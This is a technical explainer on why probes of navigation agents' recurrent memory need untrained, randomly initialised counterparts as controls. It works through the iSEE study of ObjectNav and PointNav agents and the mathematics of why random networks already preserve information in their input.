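# Randomly initialised networks as controls when probing visual navigation agents

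## What a probe on a navigation agent measures, and why an untrained copy is needed

A visual navigation agent is a program, now usually a neural network, that uses camera images to move through a real or simulated building, choosing one small movement at a time until it reaches a goal. The agents discussed here learn to do this through training, without a hand-written map or rules for avoiding walls. The training is mostly reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs) so that actions followed by reward become more likely. It is hard to tell what the network has learned from its behaviour alone, so researchers train small models, called probes, to predict a known fact, such as the distance to the target, from the network's internal activity.

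A probe can also recover facts about the surroundings from the activity of an untrained network, which has random weights and cannot navigate. To attribute such a result to training, researchers have to run the probe on both the trained agent and an untrained network with the same architecture, then compare the results.

### One time step of an agent

The agents that Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022), in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, probed make a convenient specimen, because they contain little beyond standard parts. At each time step the simulator supplies a camera image. The visual encoder, a convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the image), turns that image into a list of numbers. The goal passes through an embedding layer, which gives each possible goal a list of numbers of its own. Both lists then enter the recurrent memory, in this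 case a gated recurrent unit or GRU, which combines them with its own state from the step before:

h_t = GRU([φ(o_t); g], h_{t−1})

Here o_t is the image at step t, φ is the visual encoder, g is the encoded goal, and h_t is the new state of the memory, a list of 512 numbers. Two linear layers take h_t as input. One outputs the policy, a probability for each available action. The other outputs the value, an estimate of future reward that is required for training. The simulator carries out an action, which moves the camera slightly, and the next step begins.

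Some agents have an LSTM (long short-term memory) where this one has a GRU. An LSTM's state consists of two lists, h_t and c_t, and *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) treats the pair as the agent's memory. In either design, the recurrent state is the only channel through which an earlier step can influence a later decision, so it is the natural place to look for anything the agent has kept about where it has been. A researcher can also probe earlier parts of the network. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) describes probes that use the output of frozen visual encoders to estimate the camera's position and orientation relative to a goal image and how far the two views overlap.

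The discussion below mostly concerns two tasks, which *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes by the kind of goal. In PointNav the agent must reach a coordinate, such as the point 100 metres along one axis and 300 along the other from its starting point. In ObjectNav it must reach any object of a given kind, such as a refrigerator, which requires some prior knowledge of what refrigerators look like and where people put them. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) later specified ObjectNav in detail. The agent starts at a random spot in an unexplored environment and must issue a stop action within about a metre of the object, at a place from which the object can be seen.

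The tasks also differ in what information the agent is given, which matters a good deal for probing. A PointNav agent usually has a position sensor ("GPS+Compass"), and in the agents of Dwivedi and colleagues this input amounts to the distance and direction of the target at every step. An ObjectNav agent is given the name of a category and has to work out the rest from images.

### From recorded activity to a score

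Both tasks normally run in simulators such as AI2-THOR and Habitat, which make probing easier. To render an image, the simulator must store the position of the camera and of every object in the scene. It can therefore report exactly, at every step, how far away the target is, which pixels belong to it and which spots on the floor the agent could reach. With a real robot, somebody would have to measure or annotate all of this. The agent never receives these records, so they can serve as labels for the probe.

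Even exact labels depend on definitions, so two papers can both report a probe for "target visibility" and have tested different things. Anderson and colleagues note that AI2-THOR marks an object as "visible" only if it is in the camera's field of view and within 1 metre of the camera. The visibility criterion that Batra and colleagues suggest as a starting point requires only one pixel of the object to be in the frame, and treats distance as a separate condition. A sofa that fills half the picture from three metres away counts as visible under the second definition but not the first.

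A probe's target is the fact it has to predict, such as whether the target object is visible in AI2-THOR. In that case, the researcher moves the agent through a set of rooms and at every step stores the memory state h_t with a label y_t, which is 1 if the simulator marks the object as visible and 0 if it does not. The researcher then fits a model p so that p(h_t) is as close as possible to y_t over all the stored pairs. The agent's weights stay frozen throughout. The simplest model is a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the 512 numbers in h_t with a threshold. Dwivedi and colleagues instead chose gradient-boosted trees because they can also capture nonlinear relations. This method builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones.

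Once p has been fitted, the researcher fixes it and tests it on memory states from episodes in other rooms, because a flexible model can fit peculiarities of the rooms it was built from. The probe score measures how well p's predictions match the simulator's labels in those other rooms. Dwivedi and colleagues use the correlation between prediction and label. Accuracy is common for yes-or-no targets, and a predicted floor plan is usually scored by its overlap with the true one. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a recent paper on drone navigation, fits one linear probe per continuous target to an LSTM state, using 250 simulation seeds for fitting and 250 different ones for scoring. It rescales every target to a common spread and reports 1 − RMSE², where RMSE is the root-mean-square error. On targets rescaled this way,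 the measure is in effect R², the share of the target's variation that the probe accounts for. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average.

A score also needs a baseline. If the target is visible at one step in ten, a probe that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time without using the memory. Correlation and R² avoid this problem because a constant answer gets no credit under either, but neither identifies the source of a good score.

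### Where a good score can come from

Wijmans and colleagues trained PointNav agents that had no camera, only a sense of their own movement, and then tested whether their memory held information about collisions. A linear classifier on the frozen LSTM state told collisions from other steps with 98% accuracy on held-out data, where guessing would give 50%. They take this as a strong sign that the agent has learned a collision sensor. Comparison with 50% rules out luck, but the agent's input already contains its position at every step, and a forward command that hardly changes the position indicates a collision. Training the same classifier on a random LSTM with the same inputs would show how much of the 98% is due to the agent's training.

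The input is the first alternative to training as an explanation for a probe's success, and that example already shows it. Input at step t is likely to leave traces in a network's state at step t, whether or not the network has any use for it. A probe that recovers the distance to the target from the memory of the PointNav agent with a target sensor may have found little more than a copy of a sensor reading.

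Architecture is another. A recurrent network mixes each new input with what remains of the old ones because of the way its connections run, so traces of earlier steps can persist in the state without any training having put them there. (Why random weights preserve so much is a subject of its own, and comes later.)

The probe is also a trained model. With enough capacity and examples, it may compute the answer itself from raw information in the agent's activity, and its score then reflects the probe's skill more than the agent's. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses this problem for a language model on a navigation task, using probes with one, two and four layers to predict the model's coming moves. The two-layer probe predicted the next move best, at 66.5% against a chance level of 25%, and the four-layer probe was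 not consistently better than the smaller ones. The researchers argue that a probe that did the navigating itself should improve as it gets larger. The lack of consistent improvement is some evidence that the probes were not doing so, but it is not conclusive, because a larger probe can also do worse by overfitting.

A probe's performance can count as evidence about the agent's training only where the input, the architecture and the probe itself don't explain it. Comparing with chance does not separate training from these three. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), for instance, linear decoders recover an agent's position from its recurrent state up to 50–100 steps into the past and future, and the plots use the agent's average displacement per step as the chance level. This baseline is sensible, since an agent that moves slowly is easy to locate, but it only accounts for what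 one could guess without the recurrent state. Any improvement over it could still come from the input, architecture, probe, training or a combination of them.

### The untrained counterpart and the training gap

An untrained counterpart is a network with the trained agent's architecture in which some or all of the weights keep their random starting values. It has the same encoder design, the same number of memory units and the same wiring. The researcher moves it along the same paths as the trained agent, so that it receives the same images and sensor readings in the same order, records its memory states, and fits a fresh probe of the same kind to them. The probe has to be fresh because unit 10 in one network has nothing to do with unit 10 in the other. The training gap is then a subtraction:

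training gap = probe score of the trained agent − probe score of its untrained counterpart

Suppose the visibility probe reaches a correlation of 0.60 on the trained agent and 0.45 on the untrained copy (invented figures). The difference is only 0.15, but a paper that reported only the trained agent's result could lead readers to attribute the full 0.60 to training.

The subtraction is meant to remove the first three sources at once. Both networks receive the same input and have the same architecture, and their probes have the same capacity and number of examples, so whatever these contribute on their own should appear in both scores. The networks differ only in their training, and what that includes depends on which weights the researcher left random. If the control keeps a visual encoder pretrained on photographs, both networks share that pretraining, and the difference in scores reflects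 only the training that came after it.

### Where the comparison comes from

The practice is older than navigation agents and began in object recognition. Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2009), in *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?*, fed the output of a single convolutional layer with random filters to a linear classifier, which got 53% of the images right on Caltech101, a standard collection of object photographs. Training the filters raised this only to 54.2%. Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011), in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, set out to explain this anomaly and tested eleven architectures with both random and trained weights. Training improved all of them, but often by less than choosing a better filter and pooling size would have. On a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a classifier working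 on raw pixels reached 28.2%, the best random network 53.2% and the best trained network 59.5%. The best random network thus achieved roughly four fifths of the best trained network's improvement over raw pixels. Saxe, Koh and colleagues suggested that researchers routinely report random-weight performance, to separate the merits of an architecture from those of a learning algorithm, and advised averaging over several random initialisations because single ones can differ widely.

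Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, applied the idea to language. They kept pretrained word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words) and used random, untrained networks to combine them into sentence representations. Over ten tasks, the best random encoder trailed InferSent, a trained one, by 1.7 points on average. They also ran probes, where the gap depended heavily on the probe target. When the probe had to identify which word from a list occurs in a sentence, a random projection scored 97.1% and InferSent 93.5%. When it had to detect whether two clauses had been swapped, which depends on word order, a random LSTM scored 63.1% and the best trained encoder 68.9%. They advised testing any sentence encoder against a randomly initialised version of itself with the same dimensions, since a classifier has more parameters when its input is longer. Wijmans and colleagues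 cite this work for their own control, in which they move an agent with random weights along the trained agent's path and take its final memory. They write that this "disentangles the agent's structure from its parameters". Dwivedi and colleagues had included random networks a year earlier for much the same reason, to find out whether what they read from their ObjectNav agents was due to training.

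## A complete example: the iSEE study of ObjectNav and PointNav agents

Dwivedi and colleagues named their method iSEE, for Interpretability System for Embodied agEnts. They wanted to test whether an agent's recurrent memory holds a given fact and to find which of its 512 units hold it. They chose a plain agent design, although more specialised agents already navigated better, because it could be used for both ObjectNav and PointNav and so make the two tasks comparable. The agents are now of historical interest, but the study is still worth following step by step because comparison with untrained networks changed some of its conclusions, and the team omitted that comparison from one analysis where it would have helped.

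### Eight networks

The team trained four agents in the furnished rooms of AI2-THOR, one for each combination of task and visual encoder. One encoder, ResNet18, is an 18-layer convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The team froze its weights, so navigation training could change only the parts of the agent after the encoder. The other encoder, which they call SimpleConv, has five convolutional layers and learned from the same reinforcement signal as the rest of the agent.

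Training ran for 300 million steps, but the ObjectNav agents stopped improving in the validation rooms (rooms kept out of training) at around 50 million. The team therefore probed the copy saved just after that point, and did the same for PointNav. The table below lists each agent's success rate at that stage and its SPL (success weighted by path length), which gives full credit only when the agent succeeds by the shortest route.

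| Trained agent | Success | SPL | Its untrained counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNav, ResNet18 | 45.8% | 0.23 | ImageNet encoder, random GRU |
| ObjectNav, SimpleConv | 12.4% | 0.056 | random encoder, random GRU |
| PointNav, ResNet18 | 92.5% | 0.755 | ImageNet encoder, random GRU |
| PointNav, SimpleConv | 87.8% | 0.712 | random encoder, random GRU |

The last column matters most for reading the results, because the team calls all four of these baselines "random" but the ResNet ones are only partly random. A ResNet baseline has the same encoder as the trained agent, with the same ImageNet weights, and only its memory starts from random values. A SimpleConv baseline is fully random. A training gap for a ResNet agent therefore measures what navigation training did to the memory behind a fixed encoder, while a gap for a SimpleConv agent measures what it did to encoder and memory together.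 The study has no ResNet with random weights, and no trained SimpleConv encoder feeding a random memory. In the paper's table of models, the cell for the random SimpleConv agent in PointNav mistakenly repeats the label of the random ResNet agent, but the two are separate networks in the surrounding text.

The study compares four trained agents with four randomly initialised counterparts, one network of each kind. Dwivedi and colleagues report no repeated training runs and no second draw of random weights, and they don't discuss seeds. Each gap is therefore the difference between one trained network and one random one. Saxe and colleagues had advised averaging over several initialisations for this reason. Without that, a reader can't tell whether a small gap comes from training or from chance in a single draw.

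### What the probes had to predict

The team chose facts that a navigator might plausibly need.

Reachability has the most complicated definition. AI2-THOR keeps a grid of floor positions where the agent can stand. The team drew three circles around the agent, with radii of two, four and six grid spacings, and marked twelve points on each at 30-degree intervals, starting from the direction the agent faces. Each of the 36 points is a yes-or-no target. A point counts as reachable if the nearest grid position where the agent can stand is within gridSize/√2 of it. This is half the diagonal of a grid square, the furthest any spot can be from its nearest grid position, so a point fails only when furniture or a wall occupies all the grid positions close to it.

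Four targets concern the object or place that the agent is looking for: its distance, its direction, whether it is visible, and how much of the image it covers. The team included the last because an object too far away to count as visible in AI2-THOR can still cover a good part of the image. They used the last two only for ObjectNav, since a PointNav target is just a coordinate.

Two more targets, the distance and direction of the starting point, describe the agent's own progress. The last group, visit history, has three yes-or-no targets: whether the agent has been at its current location before, whether it has been there facing the same way, and whether it has been there facing the same way with the camera at the same tilt. The team also tried to predict collisions.

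### The replayed trajectories and the probes

A competent agent moving by itself takes similar paths each time and seldom bumps into anything or returns to a place it has already seen, so its recordings would contain few examples of several events that the probes had to detect. The team therefore had a person steer through the rooms, with instructions to explore them completely, collide with things on purpose and go back to earlier locations. They then forced all eight networks along the recorded paths, which also gave every network the same images.

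The recordings cover 59 episodes in the training rooms, averaging 480 steps, and 42 in the validation rooms, averaging 470. This gives about 28,000 memory states for fitting the probes and 20,000 for testing them. Neighbouring steps in an episode show nearly the same view from nearly the same place. For a fact that changes slowly, such as the distance from the start, the 42 validation episodes are therefore a better guide to how much independent evidence there is than the 20,000 states.

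The team fitted one gradient-boosted tree model with a depth of 10 for every network and every target. Each tree in the series applies up to ten successive tests, such as whether unit 10 is above a certain value, before it outputs a number. Trees can capture nonlinear relations, and they also suited the method the team later used to rank the units, which is exact for trees but only approximate for many other models. The score is the correlation between prediction and label in the validation rooms. Fitting and testing took eight seconds on an ordinary graphics card, so the time needed for probing doesn't justify using only one random network per agent.

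### Trained against random

The paper's main text includes only one probe result as a number. For the spot two grid spacings straight ahead of the ResNet agent in ObjectNav, the probe's predictions of reachability had a correlation of 0.45 with the labels. The team also reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.75 for this case. This means that, given a random moment when the spot is reachable and another when it is blocked, the probe ranks the reachable one higher three times out of four, compared with half the time for guessing. Squaring the correlation gives about 0.20, so the predictions account for only about a fifth of the variation in the labels.

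The other scores are shown in charts. Dwivedi's doctoral dissertation, *Understanding how visual information is represented in humans and machines* (2022), reprints the study with the same charts. Anyone who needs exact values can compute them from the recorded memory states and labels that Dwivedi and colleagues released, using their script for comparing a trained agent with its untrained baseline. The table gives the ordering that the team describes.

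| Probe target | ObjectNav, ResNet agent and its counterpart | PointNav, all four networks |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | trained agent much higher | good scores for trained and random networks alike |
| Target distance and direction | trained agent higher | good scores for trained and random networks alike |
| Target visibility and image share | trained agent higher | not among the targets |
| Visit history | trained agent higher | no result in the main text |
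| Distance and direction of the start | no gap, both scores low | trained agents predict the distance |
| Collision | low scores in all ObjectNav networks | no result in the main text |

#### ObjectNav

In ObjectNav, the clear gap between the trained agent and its partly random counterpart is in reachability. iSEE also describes the trained agent's correlations for the target and visit history as higher, but doesn't quantify the difference. The ImageNet encoder cannot explain any of these differences, because both agents have the same one. The scores must have risen because of what navigation training changed in the parts of the network after the encoder. This is the strongest inference in the study, and the comparison with the partly random counterpart makes it possible.

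Most of what the probe found seems to concern the floor in the current image, so the result does not show that the agent carries a plan of the room. On all three circles, the reachability scores are best straight ahead of the agent and fall towards its back on both sides. If the agent remembered the layout, the scores would also be good for the places behind it, many of which it saw a moment ago. Training has made the memory state a better summary of the current image for predicting reachability.

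The trained agent's correlations for the distance and direction of the starting point were low and about the same as the baselines', so the team concluded that the agent had not learned this information from ObjectNav training.

The SimpleConv agent had as much ObjectNav training as the ResNet agent but succeeded in only 12.4% of episodes, and its reachability scores were also poor. The team points out that a probe could predict reachability well only from the network that navigated well. This suggests a link between the two, but the agents also have different encoders, and better image features might improve navigation and probe scores independently. The team does not rank the trained SimpleConv agent against its own random counterpart in ObjectNav, so the findings for this task come from a single pair of networks.

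#### PointNav

In PointNav, probes predicted reachability well from the trained agents at all angles, including directly behind the agent. But they also succeeded on both random networks, one of which had never been trained, so the results from the trained agents alone are not good evidence that PointNav agents learn the layout of the space around them. Dwivedi and colleagues call this success on the random networks surprising, given what they had found in ObjectNav.

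They suspected the sensor that supplies the distance and direction of the target at every step, so they tested the agent with one input disabled at a time. When they replaced the image with zeros and left the sensor working, places behind the agent became easier to predict than places in front. They explain that if the distance to the target has just changed, the agent has just moved, so the place it came from must be somewhere it can stand. Working this out takes two successive sensor readings and no understanding of rooms. A memory with random weights can supply the readings to the probe, which can then make the inference.

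When the team replaced the sensor's output with random noise and left the images unchanged, the ObjectNav pattern returned, with better scores in front than behind. The results differed between the two encoders. The trained ResNet agent did no better than its counterpart, and the team concluded that ImageNet features are already sufficient for the reachability that PointNav requires. The trained SimpleConv agent did better than its random counterpart on the spot straight ahead. This difference makes sense because the ResNet counterpart's encoder had already learned from a great many photographs, leaving less for navigation training to add, while the SimpleConv counterpart's encoder had not been trained at all.

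The missing ResNet gap warrants some caution. The team's description suggests that they fed the noise to agents trained with a working sensor. If so, the trained memory received noise through the input it depended on most. Training may have given that input a large influence on the memory state, so the noise would disturb the trained network more than the random one and could hide a gap that exists under normal conditions. Retraining the agents without the sensor would settle this, though they could not do PointNav in the usual sense because they would not know where to go.

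Comparing the ObjectNav and PointNav results also shows how much the effect of training depends on the task. The two ResNet agents have the same frozen encoder and the same type of memory, and the team moved them along the same paths. Training for ObjectNav raised the reachability score well above that of the untrained counterpart, but training for PointNav did not, as far as the images-only test can show. The PointNav agent has a sensor that points to the target, so it has less need to extract the state of the floor from its images. This fits the team's view that PointNav agents rely less on vision.

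Probes could predict the target's distance and direction from all four PointNav networks, as expected, since every network receives both as sensor input. When the team replaced the sensor's output with noise, the probes could no longer predict either.

The distance from the start is more interesting because no sensor provides it. Probes could predict it from the trained PointNav agents while the sensor was working, and the team lists this "progress from the initial spawn location" among its main findings. Examining individual units made it clearer what the probes were using to predict this distance.

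### Which units the probes use

To find the units behind a prediction, the team used SHAP, a method that divides the output of a model among its inputs. The idea comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed a fair way to share out what a group of players has earned together. Here the players are the 512 units and the earnings are the probe's prediction for one memory state. Let f(S) be the prediction when the probe has access only to the units in the set S. The share of unit i is then

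φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where n is 512 and the sum runs over all sets S that leave out unit i. The bracket on the right is the change that unit i makes when it joins the units in S. The factor in front turns the sum into an average over all the orders in which the units could join.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a probe uses two units, A and B. Its predicted probability that the target is visible is 0.1 with neither unit, 0.4 with A alone, 0.2 with B alone, and 0.7 with both. Adding A raises the probability by 0.3 if A comes first and by 0.5 if it comes second, so A's share is the average, 0.4. Adding B raises it by 0.1 or 0.3, so B's share is 0.2. The two shares add up to the full rise from 0.1 to 0.7. To rank units, the team averaged the absolute value of each unit's share over all memory states in the validation set.

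In the ResNet agent for ObjectNav, unit 10 was one of the top units for target visibility. In an episode where the target was a bowl, the unit's value was negative when the agent stood about three metres away and positive at about one metre. High values of unit 402 coincided with a blocked path straight ahead. The target representation was sparse in both tasks, involving about 50 of the 512 units in ObjectNav and 5 in PointNav.

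The ranking also casts doubt on the finding about the distance from the start. The units that mattered most to that probe were almost constant throughout an episode, so they could not on their own track how far the agent had moved. Two of the top 20 units were also among the relevant ones for the distance to the target. The team suggests that the trees combined constant units with a unit that carries the target distance, which the sensor supplies. This could work if each episode's constant reflects the initial distance to the target. An agent that started ten metres from the target and is now four metres from it must have moved at least six metres. If the team is right, the probe did part of the calculation, and the agent need not represent its distance from the start.

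A SHAP ranking shows which units the probe relies on, so it describes the network only indirectly. If two units carry the same information, the trees may use one and neglect the other. Dwivedi and colleagues also report this analysis for trained agents only, so the counts of 50 and 5 lack the control that the scores have. Their released script for the analysis has settings for the encoder, the task and the probe target, and its description refers to a trained agent. Running it on the random networks would have taken little extra work, since their memory states were already on disk. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether training concentrated the target information in a few units or whether boosted trees tend to rely on a few units in any network of this size.

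### Removing units from the trained agents

The team acknowledged that SHAP does not establish causes, and went on to test whether the agents use the units that the probes had picked out. To remove a unit they fixed it at its average value over the training episodes. They then let the agent navigate by itself and recorded its success, its SPL and the length of its episodes. As a comparison they removed randomly chosen units from the same trained agent. ("Random" in these charts describes the choice of units, whereas in the probe charts it describes networks with random weights.)

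In the ResNet agent for ObjectNav, removing the top 10 units for target visibility reduced SPL far more than removing 50 random units. As more target units were removed, the agent first took longer to find its target and then often failed to find it, which lowered the success rate. These effects on behaviour are a different kind of evidence for the claim of sparseness.

Removing the reachability units lowered SPL, though by less than removing the target units did, and raised the success rate. The researchers tentatively suggest that the agent explored more. After the probe comparison, they had written that reachability, target information and visit history are "very crucial" for ObjectNav. The removal experiment does not support that claim for reachability, because the agent found its target more often without the units that carry reachability most strongly. Training did make reachability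 easier to read from the agent's memory, and the agent seems to use it to travel efficiently. The researchers did not remove any units for visit history.

For PointNav, iSEE ran the experiment on the SimpleConv agent. Removing 50 random units, about a tenth of the memory, made almost no difference. iSEE takes this as a sign of redundancy, but it would also be expected if many units carry nothing that the task needs. Removing the units for reachability made almost no difference either, which agrees with the probe comparison, where random networks also gave good reachability scores. A probe can read reachability from the memory state, but the agent does not appear to depend on those units.

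When 50 of the units for distance from the start were removed, the PointNav agent's success and SPL fell almost to zero, and it wandered until the 500-step limit ended the episode. But 6 of those 50 units were also among the top 50 for distance to the target, and removing these 6 alone again made performance drop drastically. So the damage came at least mostly from losing the target distance. iSEE does not report what happens when the other 44 units are removed and the 6 are kept, which could show whether the agent makes any use of its distance from the start.

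The team did not repeat the removals on the untrained networks. This omission matters much less than the one in the SHAP analysis. An untrained agent hardly ever reaches its target, so removing units could hardly lower its performance. Removing other units from the same trained agent is also a more informative comparison for testing what that agent uses.

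## Why an untrained network already gives high probe scores

A network with fixed weights computes its memory state from its inputs and from nothing else. Anything that a probe can find out about an unfamiliar room from h_t must therefore have been present in the images and sensor readings up to step t. Information theory expresses this as the data-processing inequality:

I(y; h_t) ≤ I(y; o_1, g_1, …, o_t, g_t)

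Here y is the probe target, o is the images, g is the goal or sensor inputs, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The inequality holds for both trained and random weights. Training can only change how much of the input the memory keeps and in what form.

A probe score measures how easily one type of probe can learn to read a fact from a limited number of examples, so it depends heavily on the form the information takes. The pixels of an image usually determine whether there is a wall straight ahead, but a linear classifier has trouble reading this from raw pixels because the wall may be light or dark, plain or patterned. An untrained network scores well if its random weights preserve most of the information in the input and leave it in a form that the probe can use.

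### Random projections

The simplest thing an untrained layer does is multiply its input by a matrix of random numbers. Suppose we take 10,000 camera frames, each a list of 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 pixels in three colours), and turn each into a list of 512 numbers in this way. The result looks like a jumble, but it keeps the distances between frames roughly intact. Johnson and Lindenstrauss proved the underlying lemma in 1984. As *Optimal Bounds for Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transformations* (2018) sets it out, for any n points and any permitted error ε there is a linear map f into k dimensions that preserves all the distances between them to within that error, provided k is at least a constant times ln n/ε². The usual proofs find f by drawing it at random, and they bound the squared distances:

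(1 − ε)‖x_i − x_j‖² ≤ ‖f(x_i) − f(x_j)‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖x_i − x_j‖²

The original number of dimensions does not appear in the condition on k, so it makes no difference how large the images are.

The error the lemma permits depends on the constant in its condition on k, so a quoted distortion means little without that constant. Rojo and Nguyen (2010), in *Improving the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma*, start from the usual condition, k ≥ 24 ln n/(3ε² − 2ε³). For n = 10,000 frames and k = 512 dimensions, this gives ε ≈ 0.45, so the distance between any two frames may change by a factor between 0.74 and 1.20. *Lecture notes on high-dimensional data* (2021) proves the lemma with a looser bound, k ≥ 48 ln n/ε², which gives ε ≈ 0.93 for the same n and k and guarantees almost nothing.

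Under the usual condition, the proof in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) shows only that a single random draw succeeds with probability at least 1/n, or 1 in 10,000 here. Using slightly more dimensions makes success on the first draw very likely. If we keep the 512 dimensions and accept a larger error instead, the same argument gives 99% confidence at ε ≈ 0.53.

These figures are for the worst of about 50 million pairs of frames. A projection with normally distributed weights changes the squared distance of a typical pair by about √(2/k), or 6% for k = 512 dimensions, and the distance itself by about 3%. Two views that differ clearly before the projection will almost always still do so afterwards.

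The lemma covers linear maps, but a network's layers also apply nonlinear functions. A linear map alone would not explain very high scores, because a linear probe on a linear projection is itself a linear function of the pixels and can't fit anything that a linear probe on the pixels could not. Amid, Anil and colleagues (2022) confirmed this in *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features*, using the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A classifier trained on a random linear projection of the images was about as accurate as one trained on the pixels, and adding dimensions to the projection did not help.

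### What convolution and nonlinearity add

Random networks with nonlinear layers can make images easier to classify than raw pixels do. Amid and colleagues gave each network a single output, drew its weights at random 3,072 times, and represented each image by the 3,072 outputs, the same number as its pixel values. A linear classifier was more accurate on these outputs than on the pixels for every architecture they tried. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a linear classifier got 3.4% of the test images right from about 150,000 pixel values and 10.3% from 4,096 random ResNet-18 features. With 31,568 features and a small two-layer network as the classifier, accuracy rose to 15.2%.

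These numbers don't transfer directly to an untrained visual encoder, because Amid and colleagues pooled thousands of random networks, whereas an agent has a single network whose outputs are correlated with each other. They do show that random nonlinear layers can make information easier to read, which a random linear projection can't. By comparison, a fully trained ResNet-18 classifies roughly 70% of ImageNet images correctly, so random features capture only a small part of the information that distinguishes object classes such as refrigerators and wardrobes.

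An untrained network's architecture affects how good its features are. In the same experiments, a shallow convolutional network gave the best random features, and making a fully connected network deeper did not help. Removing ResNet-18's skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, made its features worse. The method of drawing the weights also mattered, especially for ResNet-18.

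Convolution is especially good at preserving spatial information. A filter may consist of 27 random numbers (three by three pixels in three colours), but its responses still form a grid arranged like the image, so a response at the bottom left comes from the bottom left of the picture. Most random filters respond to some kind of contrast, so the edge between floor and wall produces a line of responses at the matching height in the grid. If the camera's height and tilt are fixed, the height of that line indicates how far away the wall is. Pooling then replaces each small neighbourhood of responses with its maximum or average, so a shift of a pixel or two changes little. None of this depends on what the filters have learned, which helps explain why random filters performed nearly as well as trained ones in the early work on object recognition by Jarrett, Saxe and their colleagues.

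### How long a random GRU remembers

The memory receives the encoded image and the goal, which we can write together as x_t = [φ(o_t); g_t]. A GRU then computes

r_t = σ(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t−1} + b_r)

z_t = σ(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t−1} + b_z)

n_t = tanh(W_n x_t + b_n + r_t ⊙ (U_n h_{t−1} + c_n))

h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ n_t + z_t ⊙ h_{t−1}

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists element by element. The W matrices act on the new input, the U matrices act on the old state, and b and c are constant offsets. The last line is the important one. For each of the 512 units, the update gate z_t sets how much of the old value to keep, and the rest of the new value comes from the candidate n_t. (Some textbooks swap the roles of z_t and 1 − z_t.)

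With small random weights and small inputs, the sums inside σ are near zero, and σ(0) = 0.5. Each unit therefore keeps about half of its old value at each step, so after ten steps about 0.5¹⁰, or 0.001, of the original value is carried over directly.

Old values also return by a second path, through U_n and the candidate. Near zero, tanh hardly changes its input, and the reset gate r_t is also about 0.5. The update is then approximately

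h_t ≈ (0.5 I + 0.25 U_n) h_{t−1} + 0.5 W_n x_t

where I is the identity matrix and the small offsets are left out. How much the second path adds depends on the size of the weights in U_n. PyTorch draws them uniformly between −1/√H and 1/√H, where H is the number of units. For 512 units this means between −0.044 and 0.044, with a variance of 1/(3H). Multiplying a list of H numbers by such a matrix shrinks its length to about 1/√3, or 0.58, of what it was. Keras and the Habitat navigation code use orthogonal initialisation, a scheme that makes the columns or rows of a matrix perpendicular to each other. They apply it to the three U matrices stacked as one, which again gives each weight a variance of 1/(3H), so the figures below hold approximately for all three.

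| Steps ago | Carried directly | With the recurrent path, average | With the recurrent path, slowest-fading pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.0010 | 0.0057 | 0.012 |
| 20 | 0.000001 | 0.00006 | 0.00015 |

The recurrent path makes the trace after ten steps about six times as strong on average, but still below 1%. Episodes in the iSEE recordings last around 470 steps, and by this calculation an untrained GRU has a useful record of only the last few.

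More importantly for probing, the recurrent matrix U_n also moves older inputs into different patterns of activity, so a probe can separate x_t from x_{t−1} and calculate the difference between them. A probe can therefore detect that the agent has just moved even when the memory is untrained. If each unit only kept half of its old value, the memory state would be a running average of recent inputs, all multiplied by the same matrix W_n, and no probe could tell a large reading now from a larger one a step ago.

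Large inputs change the calculation because they push the gates away from 0.5. With PyTorch's initial weights and an encoder that supplies 512 numbers of about size 1, the sum inside the update gate varies between units with a standard deviation of about 0.58. Roughly a dozen of the 512 units will be at least two standard deviations above the average, which gives them a gate of 0.76 or more. If the view changes little, the gates stay near these values, and a unit with a gate of 0.76 still has 0.76¹⁰, or 6%, of its old value after ten steps. The same inputs make other units lose their old values faster. Anyone who runs the control can check this with a few lines of code that record the gate values along the replayed trajectories.

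An LSTM has a forget gate instead of a GRU's update gate. By default, PyTorch starts the forget gate near 0.5, while Keras adds a bias of 1, which raises it to 0.73. At 0.73, 4% of the original cell state remains after ten steps. Two untrained LSTMs of the same size can therefore have quite different memory spans.

### Which facts should score high without training

The calculation gives rough expectations for an untrained network, which a researcher can write down before running any probe.

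| Probe target | Where the input contains it | Expected untrained score |
|---|---|---|
| Target distance and direction in PointNav | sensor reading at every step | high |
| Collision, for an agent with a position sensor | last two readings and the last action | fairly high |
| Free floor straight ahead | current image | moderate to high |
| Target visibility in ObjectNav | current image, after recognising the object | low with a random encoder, higher with a pretrained one |
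| Whether the agent has been here before | an image from perhaps hundreds of steps ago | low |
| Distance from the start, without a position sensor | the sum of all movements so far | low |

Results from iSEE's random PointNav networks support the first row, which describes the easiest case. The third row is less certain, because iSEE's partly random ObjectNav network did much worse than the trained one on reachability. A fact can be present in the current image and still be hard for a probe to read after a random memory has mixed it with the rest of the image.

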